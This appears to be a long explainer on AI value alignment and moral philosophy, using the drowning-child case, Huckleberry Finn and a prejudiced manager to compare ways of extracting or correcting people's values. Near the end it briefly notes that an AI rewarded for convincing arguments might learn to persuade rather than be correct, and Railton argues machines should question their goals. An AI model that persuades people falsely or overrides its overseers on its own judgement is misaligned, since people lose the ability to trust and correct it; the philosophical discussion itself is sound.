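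The same reader pointed out that the compromise can change with how the program divides the world into outcomes. If it lists two outcomes as one because everybody agrees they are the same, the distances between people's rankings change. Ku assumed that somebody, or an oracle, had already supplied the right list of outcomes.

Much work remains on the code. Ku reported that about 42% of its procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because it is hard to test a program written for an infinitely powerful computer. When a reader asked how many scientific breakthroughs it would take to map each brain to its rational self's values, she replied that she knew of only one part that no computer could calculate, the Kolmogorov complexity, and that an approximation could replace it. She hoped others would treat the whole as a scaffold and replace parts of it with better theories.

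### Distortions and changes of mind

The result in the illustration depends heavily on which changes the program counts as distortions. If it stopped counting the woman's fondness for her neighbours as a distortion, and scored that future at 0.9 for being free of distortion, the village would get 60% of the weight and her rational values would lean towards the near child.

A commenter objected to Ku that one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. She expected this to include the effects of noise, biases and mere associations, but that is a prediction about people, not part of the definition. The commenter also worried that removing distortions would remove much of what makes people individuals. Ku does not believe in standards common to every possible mind, but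 she expects humans to share a good deal because of their evolution, with some differences from upbringing and environment. Even people with the same standard could keep their differences if the standard took account of what each person is like now.

Ku's definition is clear, but it can rule out changes that look like moral progress. Huck comes to care about Jim by travelling with him on a raft. He does not consult a standard for revising his values, and the standards he is aware of require him to return to his old ones. If affection merely changed his values, Ku's program would have to count the change as a distortion.

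Ku could reply that Huck has a standard he isn't aware of, perhaps that knowing a man well is a good way to learn how much he matters. Her program looks for the standards people rely on when they reflect, whether or not they can state them. This seems a plausible account of Huck, but he could instead have an unstated standard against letting friendship cloud his judgement, in which case his affection for Jim is a distortion after all. The program must choose the account that gives the simplest and most charitable description of his brain. Nobody knows which one it would choose, or whether the choice would depend on small details of how it measures simplicity.

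Standards can also conflict. Ku would not call a higher-order standard a distortion just because the person ends up rejecting it. She compares it to a reason that has some weight until a stronger one overrules it. The program judges each standard by another, unless the standard applies to itself. This lets Porter's regress stop at standards that meet their own criteria, but those include a rule never to reconsider one's values.

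### People who refuse to reconsider

One of Ku's readers raised a version of this problem, suggesting that people's moral views depend heavily on the "status games" they play, meaning the ways they compete for standing in their group. Someone can gain standing by showing that nothing will ever shake his convictions. If many people play such games, they may want to prevent any further reflection from changing their moral views.

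Ku agreed that people's views often fail to follow from their deeper standards, partly because of status games. She did not think this was a problem for her theory, which excludes such influences and considers only the paths of reflection on which people reason correctly. A person's conscious wish to keep their views fixed has little weight unless it fits the standards they rely on when reflecting.

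Ku thought the objection was a greater problem for a 2012 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which would simulate whole people and let them think. The simulation would include their biases, and after long enough in such strange conditions they might stagnate, go mad or turn into different people. Ku preferred to isolate the process of moral reasoning and extrapolate only that. But she had found brains too messy to extract their standards from directly, and her program also simulates how people would continue. It relies on the weighting to protect it from their biases, so her reply is only as good as the program's ability to recognise a distortion.

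Her reply works well for a man who wants to freeze his views only to impress his friends. Away from them, he would probably admit that he might be wrong. Suppose instead that a slave-owner's deepest standard is loyalty to his forefathers' ways, and that he would never approve of a change, however long he reflected. By Ku's definition, the future self who keeps slaves meets his standards best, and the one who frees them has suffered a distortion.

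Yudkowsky considered a milder case. Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this volition muddled. Fred's indignation shows that he cares about more than getting box A. A slave-owner who feels no such surprise and accepts every consequence of his view has no inconsistency for the AI to use in correcting him.

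Richard Chappell, a philosopher quoted in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, raised the same difficulty in a reply there. Bob might insist that abortion is wrong even though this conflicts with other things he says, and perhaps no argument would ever change his mind. Chappell thinks morality involves standards that all fully reasonable people share, so he would still call Bob mistaken. He doubted that any method based on what Bob would believe after hearing facts and arguments could yield that verdict.

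The method could do so if it extrapolated a more reasonable Bob, who notices when his beliefs conflict. Bob may want to be reasonable, in which case the correction comes from his own standards. If he doesn't, whoever makes him more reasonable is imposing a standard that isn't his, even if it is a very good one.

Yudkowsky thought such people were rare. He argued that even psychopaths share other people's moral standards if, once fully informed, they would take a pill to become normal. Some commenters suspected that many ordinary people would take a pill to become psychopaths, at least if it did not harm their social lives. If they were right, a change that most of us would consider for the worse could also be acceptable by a person's own standards.

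Combining people's values may limit the damage, because the views of one stubborn slave-owner would count for little among billions. That protection depends on other people having better standards, so it would be weak if many people shared the slave-owner's views.

### What a theory of moral meaning can justify

Ku bases her program on a theory of what moral thoughts are about. Roughly, when the woman wonders what she ought to value, she is asking what her own higher-order standards would lead to. If the theory is correct, it might seem that the program's output must be right by definition. Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, argue against this kind of inference. They do not discuss AI, and their main example is a theory by the philosopher Richard Boyd:

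1. The word "right" refers to whatever property regulates how people use the word, so that over time their beliefs about what is right become truer of that property.
2. Suppose researchers discover that this property is satisfying as many desires as possible.
3. It follows that an act is right exactly when it satisfies as many desires as possible.

If the argument worked, studying how people talk would settle an old moral dispute. Hambly and Yeo give three reasons for thinking that the argument doesn't support its conclusion, though they don't claim that the conclusion is false.

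One objection is that people do not accept that a property matters morally until they have checked, for example by considering particular cases or asking directly whether satisfying desires is what makes acts right. A good theory of moral language has to respect this habit, but the argument ignores it, so the evidence for the theory is also evidence against using it in this way.

The argument also risks being circular. Philosophers test a theory of what "right" refers to partly by whether it agrees with moral judgements they already accept, such as that giving to charity is right. They can't then use the theory to support those judgements. Hambly and Yeo compare this to a zoo visitor who sees striped animals, concludes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not painted mules. The visitor had to assume they were not painted mules to reach the first conclusion.

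Finally, the theory is a detour. The moral judgements that support it would support the conclusion just as well without it.

Some theories do better than Boyd's. One says that "right" refers to whatever fits the moral beliefs ordinary people will hold after debate and critical reflection. People who reflect in this way do check whether a property matters, so Hambly and Yeo accept that this version may avoid their first two objections, but it is still needlessly indirect.

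Ku's theory resembles this version, because her program simulates people who revise their values by their own standards. If the simulated woman compares many cases and decides that distance does not matter, she has checked whether it does. But her reasons for the conclusion are the comparisons she made, and the theory that "ought" refers to whatever she would conclude gives her no further reason. If the simulated slave-owner decides to keep his slaves, the theory gives the rest of us no reason to think he is right.

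An engineer might answer that she wants an AI with good goals and doesn't need the theory to prove anything. People often rely on experts whose reasoning they haven't followed. Hambly and Yeo allow for this when they imagine an oracle that announces the true theory of moral meaning, but they argue that we could rely on the oracle only because it must have checked for itself. So the engineer needs some reason to believe that the simulated people check well, and she can't get it from the definition of her program.

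Ku has suggested some checks, though not in reply to Hambly and Yeo. People could test whether their concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. They could also require the AI to show its reasoning, and see how it does on unrelated philosophical problems. Ideally, the program's theory would correct itself, so that an adequate starting theory would eventually lead to the right one. These are sensible precautions, and the first relies on people's present judgement, as Hambly and Yeo would expect.

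Present judgement is a poor guide if the program is meant to improve on it. Ku observes that even history's most virtuous people had moral flaws that are glaring in hindsight, and she believes that a superintelligent AI will need to be better at ethics than any human. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. He pointed out that most abolitionists of 1800, shown the America of 2000, would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. A judge from their time might have rejected that future for the wrong reason, and a judge today could make the same kind of mistake.

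The simulated people would at least have more time to think than the Last Judge. Ku leaves open what standards the program would find in them, but she suspects these standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until the two agree. Hambly and Yeo list the same procedure among the ordinary ways of checking what matters morally.

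## Deciding which principle is mistaken when stated and followed principles conflict

When a person's stated and followed principles conflict, there are four possibilities. The woman in the drowning case, who says distance does not matter but saves the near child, could be an example of any of them.

| Possibility | Example | In the drowning case |
|---|---|---|
| The stated principle is wrong | Huckleberry Finn says he ought to turn Jim in, but protects him | People owe much more to those nearby |
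| The followed principle is wrong | A manager says race is irrelevant, but gives black applicants lower marks than equally good white ones | Every child counts the same, so she should have saved the two |
| Both are wrong | A slave-owner says every runaway deserves a whipping, but whips only those he dislikes | Distance matters a little, but not enough to outweigh a second life |
| The conflict is only apparent | A man says lying is wrong, but lies to a murderer about where his friend is, an exception he would always have allowed | She meant that distance does not change what a life is worth, which is compatible with a special duty to a child she can see |

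People state their principles briefly and leave out the exceptions, so an apparent conflict is easy to mistake for a real one. Asking them about exceptions helps, but the manager could also claim one. He might say, and believe, that he had always meant applicants who would "fit in".

### Huckleberry Finn and the prejudiced manager

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) uses Mark Twain's novel to examine what happens when someone's feelings oppose a bad morality. Huck grew up in rural Missouri, where people treated owning slaves like owning anything else. While helping Jim escape slavery on a raft, he asks himself what Jim's owner ever did to him that he should treat her so meanly. He paddles off to report Jim, but when two men hunting for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, he says "white". Afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do the right thing. Twain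 described the episode as one where "a sound heart & a deformed conscience come into collision".

Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Huck has only a feeling against it, and he never makes that feeling into an argument. An AI that considered only Huck's arguments would have turned Jim in.

Sympathy can also mislead people, so Bennett did not conclude that it should overrule principle. A mother who, out of sympathy, won't let the doctor near her sick, frightened child may be wrong. People also don't always act on the sympathy they feel. Heinrich Himmler told SS generals to carry out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows", and he regarded the strain on his own feelings as a burden that duty required him to bear.

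Bennett advised people to keep checking their principles against their sympathies, without giving sympathy a "blank cheque". For example, he thought it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, despite ghastly incidents that might have turned a sympathetic soldier into a pacifist. He gave no rule for when sympathy should override principle. In the drowning case, the woman feels more sympathy for the near child, but perhaps only because she can see that child. If she could see the other two, she might feel more sympathy for them.

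Philosophers also disagree about which principle Huck was following. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck's travels with Jim taught him to see Jim as a person, although Huck never consciously drew that conclusion. Clarke (2020), who discusses this account in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, suggests that Huck may have concluded only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. Either belief would explain why Huck lied to the slave hunters.

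Clarke's reading fits the end of the novel better. By then Jim is a captive in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom wants the escape to resemble an adventure story, so the boys leave Jim there for three weeks, fill the cabin with rats and snakes, and hide a piece of metal in his food that damages his teeth. Huck is delighted with how well the trick with the metal works. He later decides that Jim is "white inside", which lets him admire Jim without changing his mind about other slaves.

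On Arpaly's reading, an AI that copied Huck's implicit principle might help every slave it met, but on Clarke's it might help only Jim. If Clarke is right, Huck's stated principle and the one he followed were both wrong, though the one he followed happened to lead to the right act on the raft.

James Montmarquet has argued that Huck deserves no praise for helping Jim, because Huck did not believe he should. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this. Engineers need to know whether a principle is right, and they can work that out without settling how much credit someone deserves for following it.

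The manager's case is the reverse of Huck's. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites research on "ordinary prejudice", unconscious associations about race, gender and other groups that can lead people to discriminate unintentionally in hiring. Psychologists disagree about how well tests of these associations predict what a particular person will do. Still, some managers surely believe in equal treatment and give black applicants lower marks anyway.

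To an observer, such a manager looks a lot like Huck. Both sincerely state a principle they don't follow, and both would condemn their own conduct if they understood what they were doing. An AI that always trusted people's words would correct the manager, but it would also send Jim back to his owner. If it always trusted their conduct instead, it would protect Jim but also copy the manager's marks. In the drowning case, it would save the two distant children if it trusted the woman's words, and the near one if it trusted her conduct.

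### Reflective equilibrium

Another approach is to revise either principle, depending on what else the person believes. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described it for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He held that people should change a rule of inference if it supports an inference they cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. When the rules and inferences agree, they justify each other.

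Rawls applied this idea to justice and called the result reflective equilibrium. The woman in the drowning case could use it roughly as follows:

1. She collects her considered judgements, so she leaves out any that she made while upset.
2. She looks for principles that fit these judgements. "Distance does not matter" fits her view that a famine abroad is as bad as one at home, but not her choice of the near child.
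3. She changes whatever she is less sure of. She might decide that she chose wrongly, or she might add a duty to people nearby.
4. In the "wide" version of the method, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them, then goes back over the earlier steps until nothing needs changing.

When a person's stated principle conflicts with a choice she has made, which one she judges mistaken depends on whether she is surer of the principle or of the choice. The method does not determine how sure she should be of either.

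The procedure handles the manager's case well. If someone showed him the pattern in his marks, he would probably be much surer that race is irrelevant than that these applicants were weak. Huck's case is harder because he was frightened, and fond of Jim, when he lied to the slave hunters. Step 1 might discard his sympathy, which is the best thing about him, and keep his calm approval of slavery. Bennett would not even call that sympathy a judgement.

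The wide version would at least make Huck consider abolitionism. Clarke argues that Huck must have known about it, since abolitionists regularly crossed the river from Illinois, where slavery was illegal. But Huck never compares abolitionism with what he learned at home. He decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and to do "whichever come handiest at the time".

The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that bad rules can pass Goodman's test. One of their examples was the gambler's fallacy, as when someone believes a roulette wheel is more likely to land on red after a run of black. Many people accept both the rule and the bets it recommends, and might keep both after thinking them over. A nineteenth-century logic textbook taught a version of the fallacy for dice. If agreement between rules and inferences were enough, these gamblers would be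 reasoning well.

Stich and Nisbett suggested that a rule is justified if it fits the considered practice of people we regard as authorities. This is reasonable for probability, but in ethics it is harder to say who the authorities are. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which professional ethicists' moral intuitions were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's.

In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that theories of good reasoning are themselves based on ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences, so no experiment could show that people are fundamentally irrational. When people answer wrongly, they may have slipped, lacked some mathematical training or understood the question differently from the experimenter. Linguists draw the same distinction between competence and performance. By the same reasoning, the woman's choice of the near child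 is evidence about what she owes the children, unless somebody can identify what misled her.

Cohen's argument is less convincing about roulette than about ethics. A gambler who bets on red after every run of black will win no more often than anyone else, so he can discover his mistake without trusting his intuitions. A slave-owner whose principles and judgements agree has no similar way to discover his. When we call his equilibrium bad, we rely on our own moral judgements. It's hard to see what else we could rely on, but that doesn't make his judgements any more reliable.

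### Explaining an intuition away

The origin of a principle might show whether to trust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that this belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true (one species is native to Australia), but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply similar reasoning to moral beliefs. Their premises are that natural selection shaped a moral belief and that it favours beliefs that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not they are true. Their conclusion is that the moral belief is unjustified.

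Peter Singer argued this way in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) against the intuition that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close range, so evolution may have given them an aversion to that kind of violence but not to killing someone by throwing a switch. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing was already possible a million years ago.

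Greene made a similar argument about distance in 2003. Our ancestors could help an injured stranger in front of them but not one on another continent, which may be why a nearby emergency moves people more than a letter from a charity. If he is right, the woman should discount her inclination to favour the nearby child and keep her stated principle.

Selim Berker replied to both of them in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). Dual-process experiments might show that an intuition comes from emotion, but not that emotion is a bad moral guide. Evolution also shaped the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, so its influence can't be a reason to reject only the other side. Berker thought the best version of the argument went roughly like this:

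1. The intuition against pushing the man responds to how close and personal the harm is.
2. How close and personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. The intuition therefore deserves no weight.

The second premise is a moral claim, and no brain scan supports it. Berker concluded that the argument does not depend on the neuroscience.

Greene later answered that science can support the first premise by revealing what influences people's judgements, which may surprise them. This seems right about the manager, who already agrees that race is irrelevant and only needs to learn that it affects his marks. But such evidence would not help Huck, who thinks it matters whether a man is a slave.

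The origin of Huck's sympathy is not much more reassuring than the origin of his principles. His principles came from a society that profited from slavery, and his sympathy may come from evolution, which we would expect to produce fellow feeling for a travelling companion whether or not that companion deserved it. A debunker who rejected both would leave Huck with no basis for deciding what to do.

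Dale and Saad do not assume that debunking arguments are sound. Their concern is that a capable AI will encounter these arguments and may change its values in response. The usual ways of training an AI offer little protection:

- An AI that imitates people needs good examples of how to respond, but the experts disagree.
- An AI that infers people's values from their behaviour has the same shortage of examples, and its makers would struggle to check how it applied those values to new arguments.
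- An AI that learns from people's ratings would depend on raters who mostly have no training in the subject.

Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work for long either, since a capable AI could rediscover them. Training it to accept only the good ones is risky too. For example, one argument against the belief that humans matter more than other animals is that the belief stems from tribalism. An AI that learned to accept this argument might reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

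Dale and Saad would rather have an AI that changes its values too little than too much, as long as people can correct it later. They propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. A bad argument for killing someone would then have to persuade many members.

The proposal relies on inaction usually being safe. Dale and Saad admit that inaction is unsafe in combat or on a motorway. It is also unsafe when the existing values are bad. If a parliament in 1800 had required unanimity, one member who supported slavery could have stopped it from freeing anyone.

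### Intuition as a learned skill

Knowing where an intuition came from can also be a reason to trust it. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares moral intuition with fluency in a language, which children acquire mostly from experience, with little instruction. On his account, people gradually learn how others think and behave, and use this knowledge to imagine what an act would lead to, how it would feel and what sort of person would do it. Even a quick judgement therefore depends on years of learning.

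Railton supports this with informal polls of his students. They gave the usual answers about turning the trolley and pushing the man. One dual-process explanation is that people object to pushing because it means killing with direct muscular force. Railton invented two cases without any force. In Beckon, the student could beckon to a large man across the track, who would step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60% and 70% said they should not beckon. In Wave, the student could wave five workers off the track, but another man would see the signal, step onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% said they should wave.

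Railton also asked how the students would feel about a roommate who had done each of these things. Most said they would trust the roommate less for pushing the man, and the answers were about the same for beckoning. For turning the trolley or waving, most said their trust would not change. He suggests the students were judging what kind of person would act this way. If so, their intuition about the footbridge is less arbitrary than Singer supposed.

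He calls the polls only suggestive, because they were not controlled experiments. The students might also have distrusted the roommate because they had already decided the act was wrong, in which case trust would not explain the judgement.

Railton's account partly supports the woman's intuition in the drowning case. She may have learned from experience that someone who could walk away from a child drowning in front of them might be an alarming neighbour. But her intuition could be right about such people and still be wrong about which children to save.

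People can also learn the wrong things. Railton acknowledges that as children learn about social life, they come to favour people they see as members of their own group. One test in the spirit of his account is whether the learner had a good chance to discover mistakes. Huck had that chance, at least about Jim, because he hears Jim mourning for his wife and children and realises with surprise that Jim cares for them as much as white people care for their families. The manager seldom finds out how well the applicants he rejected would have done, so he keeps his low opinion of them.

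This test gets both cases right, unlike a rule of always trusting what people say or always trusting what they do. But it doesn't work everywhere. A slave-owner may spend his life among slaves and learn little about them because they are afraid to tell him what they think. Huck learned about only one man, and if Clarke is right, he treated that man as an exception.

### Preferences about preferences

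Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof about planners and reward functions, has proposed relying partly on what people want to want. In a 2019 research agenda, he starts with the many small preferences a person reveals when she compares imagined situations, and tries to combine them into one set of values. Her preferences about those preferences, or "meta-preferences", help determine how much each should count. These meta-preferences, like Ku's higher-order standards, come from the person's own mind.

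The manager wishes that race did not influence him, so this method would reduce the influence of his prejudice. Huck wishes he were someone who would return runaways, so his meta-preferences count against Jim. An AI that used these meta-preferences would protect Jim only if Huck's affection for him outweighed them.

A lot depends on how much influence the meta-preferences have. In the earlier calculation, the woman acted as if a near life were worth 4.2 distant ones. Suppose she wishes she did not feel the extra 3.2. Let *k* be the share of the extra that remains after the AI has taken her wish into account:

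value of a near life = 1 + 3.2*k*

The AI should save the two distant children if this value is below 2, that is, if *k* is less than about 0.31. For that, her wish would have to remove more than two-thirds of the extra. She may have no view on how much it should remove, so the engineer would have to choose the amount.

Armstrong has also suggested breaking a mistaken preference into parts. A believer who wants to spend eternity praising God may value humility, ecstatic joy and gratitude. If God does not exist, an AI could disregard gratitude that was only for God and still respect the rest.

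Huck's wish to turn Jim in can be broken up in a similar way. A critic Bennett quotes says that Huck cares about honesty and gratitude, which are good things to care about. The trouble comes from his assumption that Jim belongs to somebody. Jim was property under Missouri law, so this assumption isn't a factual mistake like believing in a god who doesn't exist. The claim that nobody can really own a person is a moral one, and the AI would need to know it was right before it could correct Huck.

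### From what people value to what they ought to value

All these methods start from facts about what people think or want. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object that such facts alone cannot establish what a machine ought to do. They call an approach "mimetic" if it imitates what people do, say or prefer, and "anchored" if it ties the machine's behaviour to moral concepts such as fairness. Even if few people tell the truth, it does not follow that not telling the truth is ethical. Combining many people's preferences does not solve the problem. For example, delegates at Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837–38 voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

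The natural reply is to add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this fills the logical gap, but they ask what justifies the premise. They also argued in 2018 that the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want all the values they see in others.

This objection works well against copying behaviour but is weaker against copying how people correct themselves. A builder could start from the premise, which many people might accept, that machines ought to have the values people would hold after careful reflection. This premise also needs a moral argument, which brain research cannot supply, but every approach has this problem, including an anchored one.

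Kim and colleagues would give machines principles that philosophers have justified by argument, and use machine learning only to check the relevant facts. One of these principles, generalisation, requires that a person's reasons for an act still make sense if everyone with those reasons does the same. In their example, a man steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everybody stole for those reasons, the shop would install better security and he could not get away with it, so the theft is wrong.

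They combine generalisation with principles of utility and respect for autonomy. In the drowning case, generalisation seems to permit saving either the nearest child or the larger number, since everyone could do either. The utility principle would presumably favour saving the two.

They wanted to avoid relying on moral intuition, but they probably did not succeed. In their example, an honest machine is allowed to lie to an armed madman who asks where someone's spouse is. They call this a well-known exception from moral philosophy, but philosophers surely accept it partly because telling him the truth seems monstrous.

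A slave-owner might also pass the generalisation test, since all slave-owners can keep their slaves at the same time, as they did for centuries. The principle of respect for autonomy would condemn him if it covers slaves, but he might well accept the principle and deny that it does.

### Leaving the philosophy to the AI

If people have to settle such questions before an AI can correct anybody, they may never finish, so some researchers conclude that the AI must be able to do philosophy itself. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about this, argues that an AI can't simply give people more power and leave them to work out their own values, because most people don't examine their values carefully and status games can push those values to extremes.

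One of Dai's examples is filial piety in China, which became so extreme that people were admired for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. He thinks such changes feel like moral progress to the people involved. To help them, an AI would need to understand what their real values are, or be able to investigate the question on their behalf.

He also thinks people working on AI safety are too confident about metaethics. Someone who is sure there are no moral facts may assume that people cannot be wrong about their own values, and design an AI accordingly. If that assumption is false, the AI would help people act on mistaken values.

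Railton notes that in a range of cultures, three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule if they consider it unduly harmful or unfair. He thinks capable machines need enough independence to question their goals in the same way, and that they should acquire it by learning among people instead of by following fixed principles. Clarke thinks Huck's story shows why conscious moral reflection matters. Huck gave up such reflection after lying to the slave hunters, and never questioned slavery itself.

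It would be hard to check whether an AI was good at philosophy. People can check a long mathematical proof step by step. Dale and Saad doubt that anyone could check a debunking argument this way, because its claims about ethics, evidence and science depend on one another. Developers could reward an AI for arguments that convince them, but it might then learn to be convincing instead of correct.

Suppose such an AI tells the woman that she was right to save the near child, and gives an argument she can't find a mistake in. If she still believes that distance does not matter, her doubt may be a sign that the argument is wrong, or it may be another intuition she should give up.
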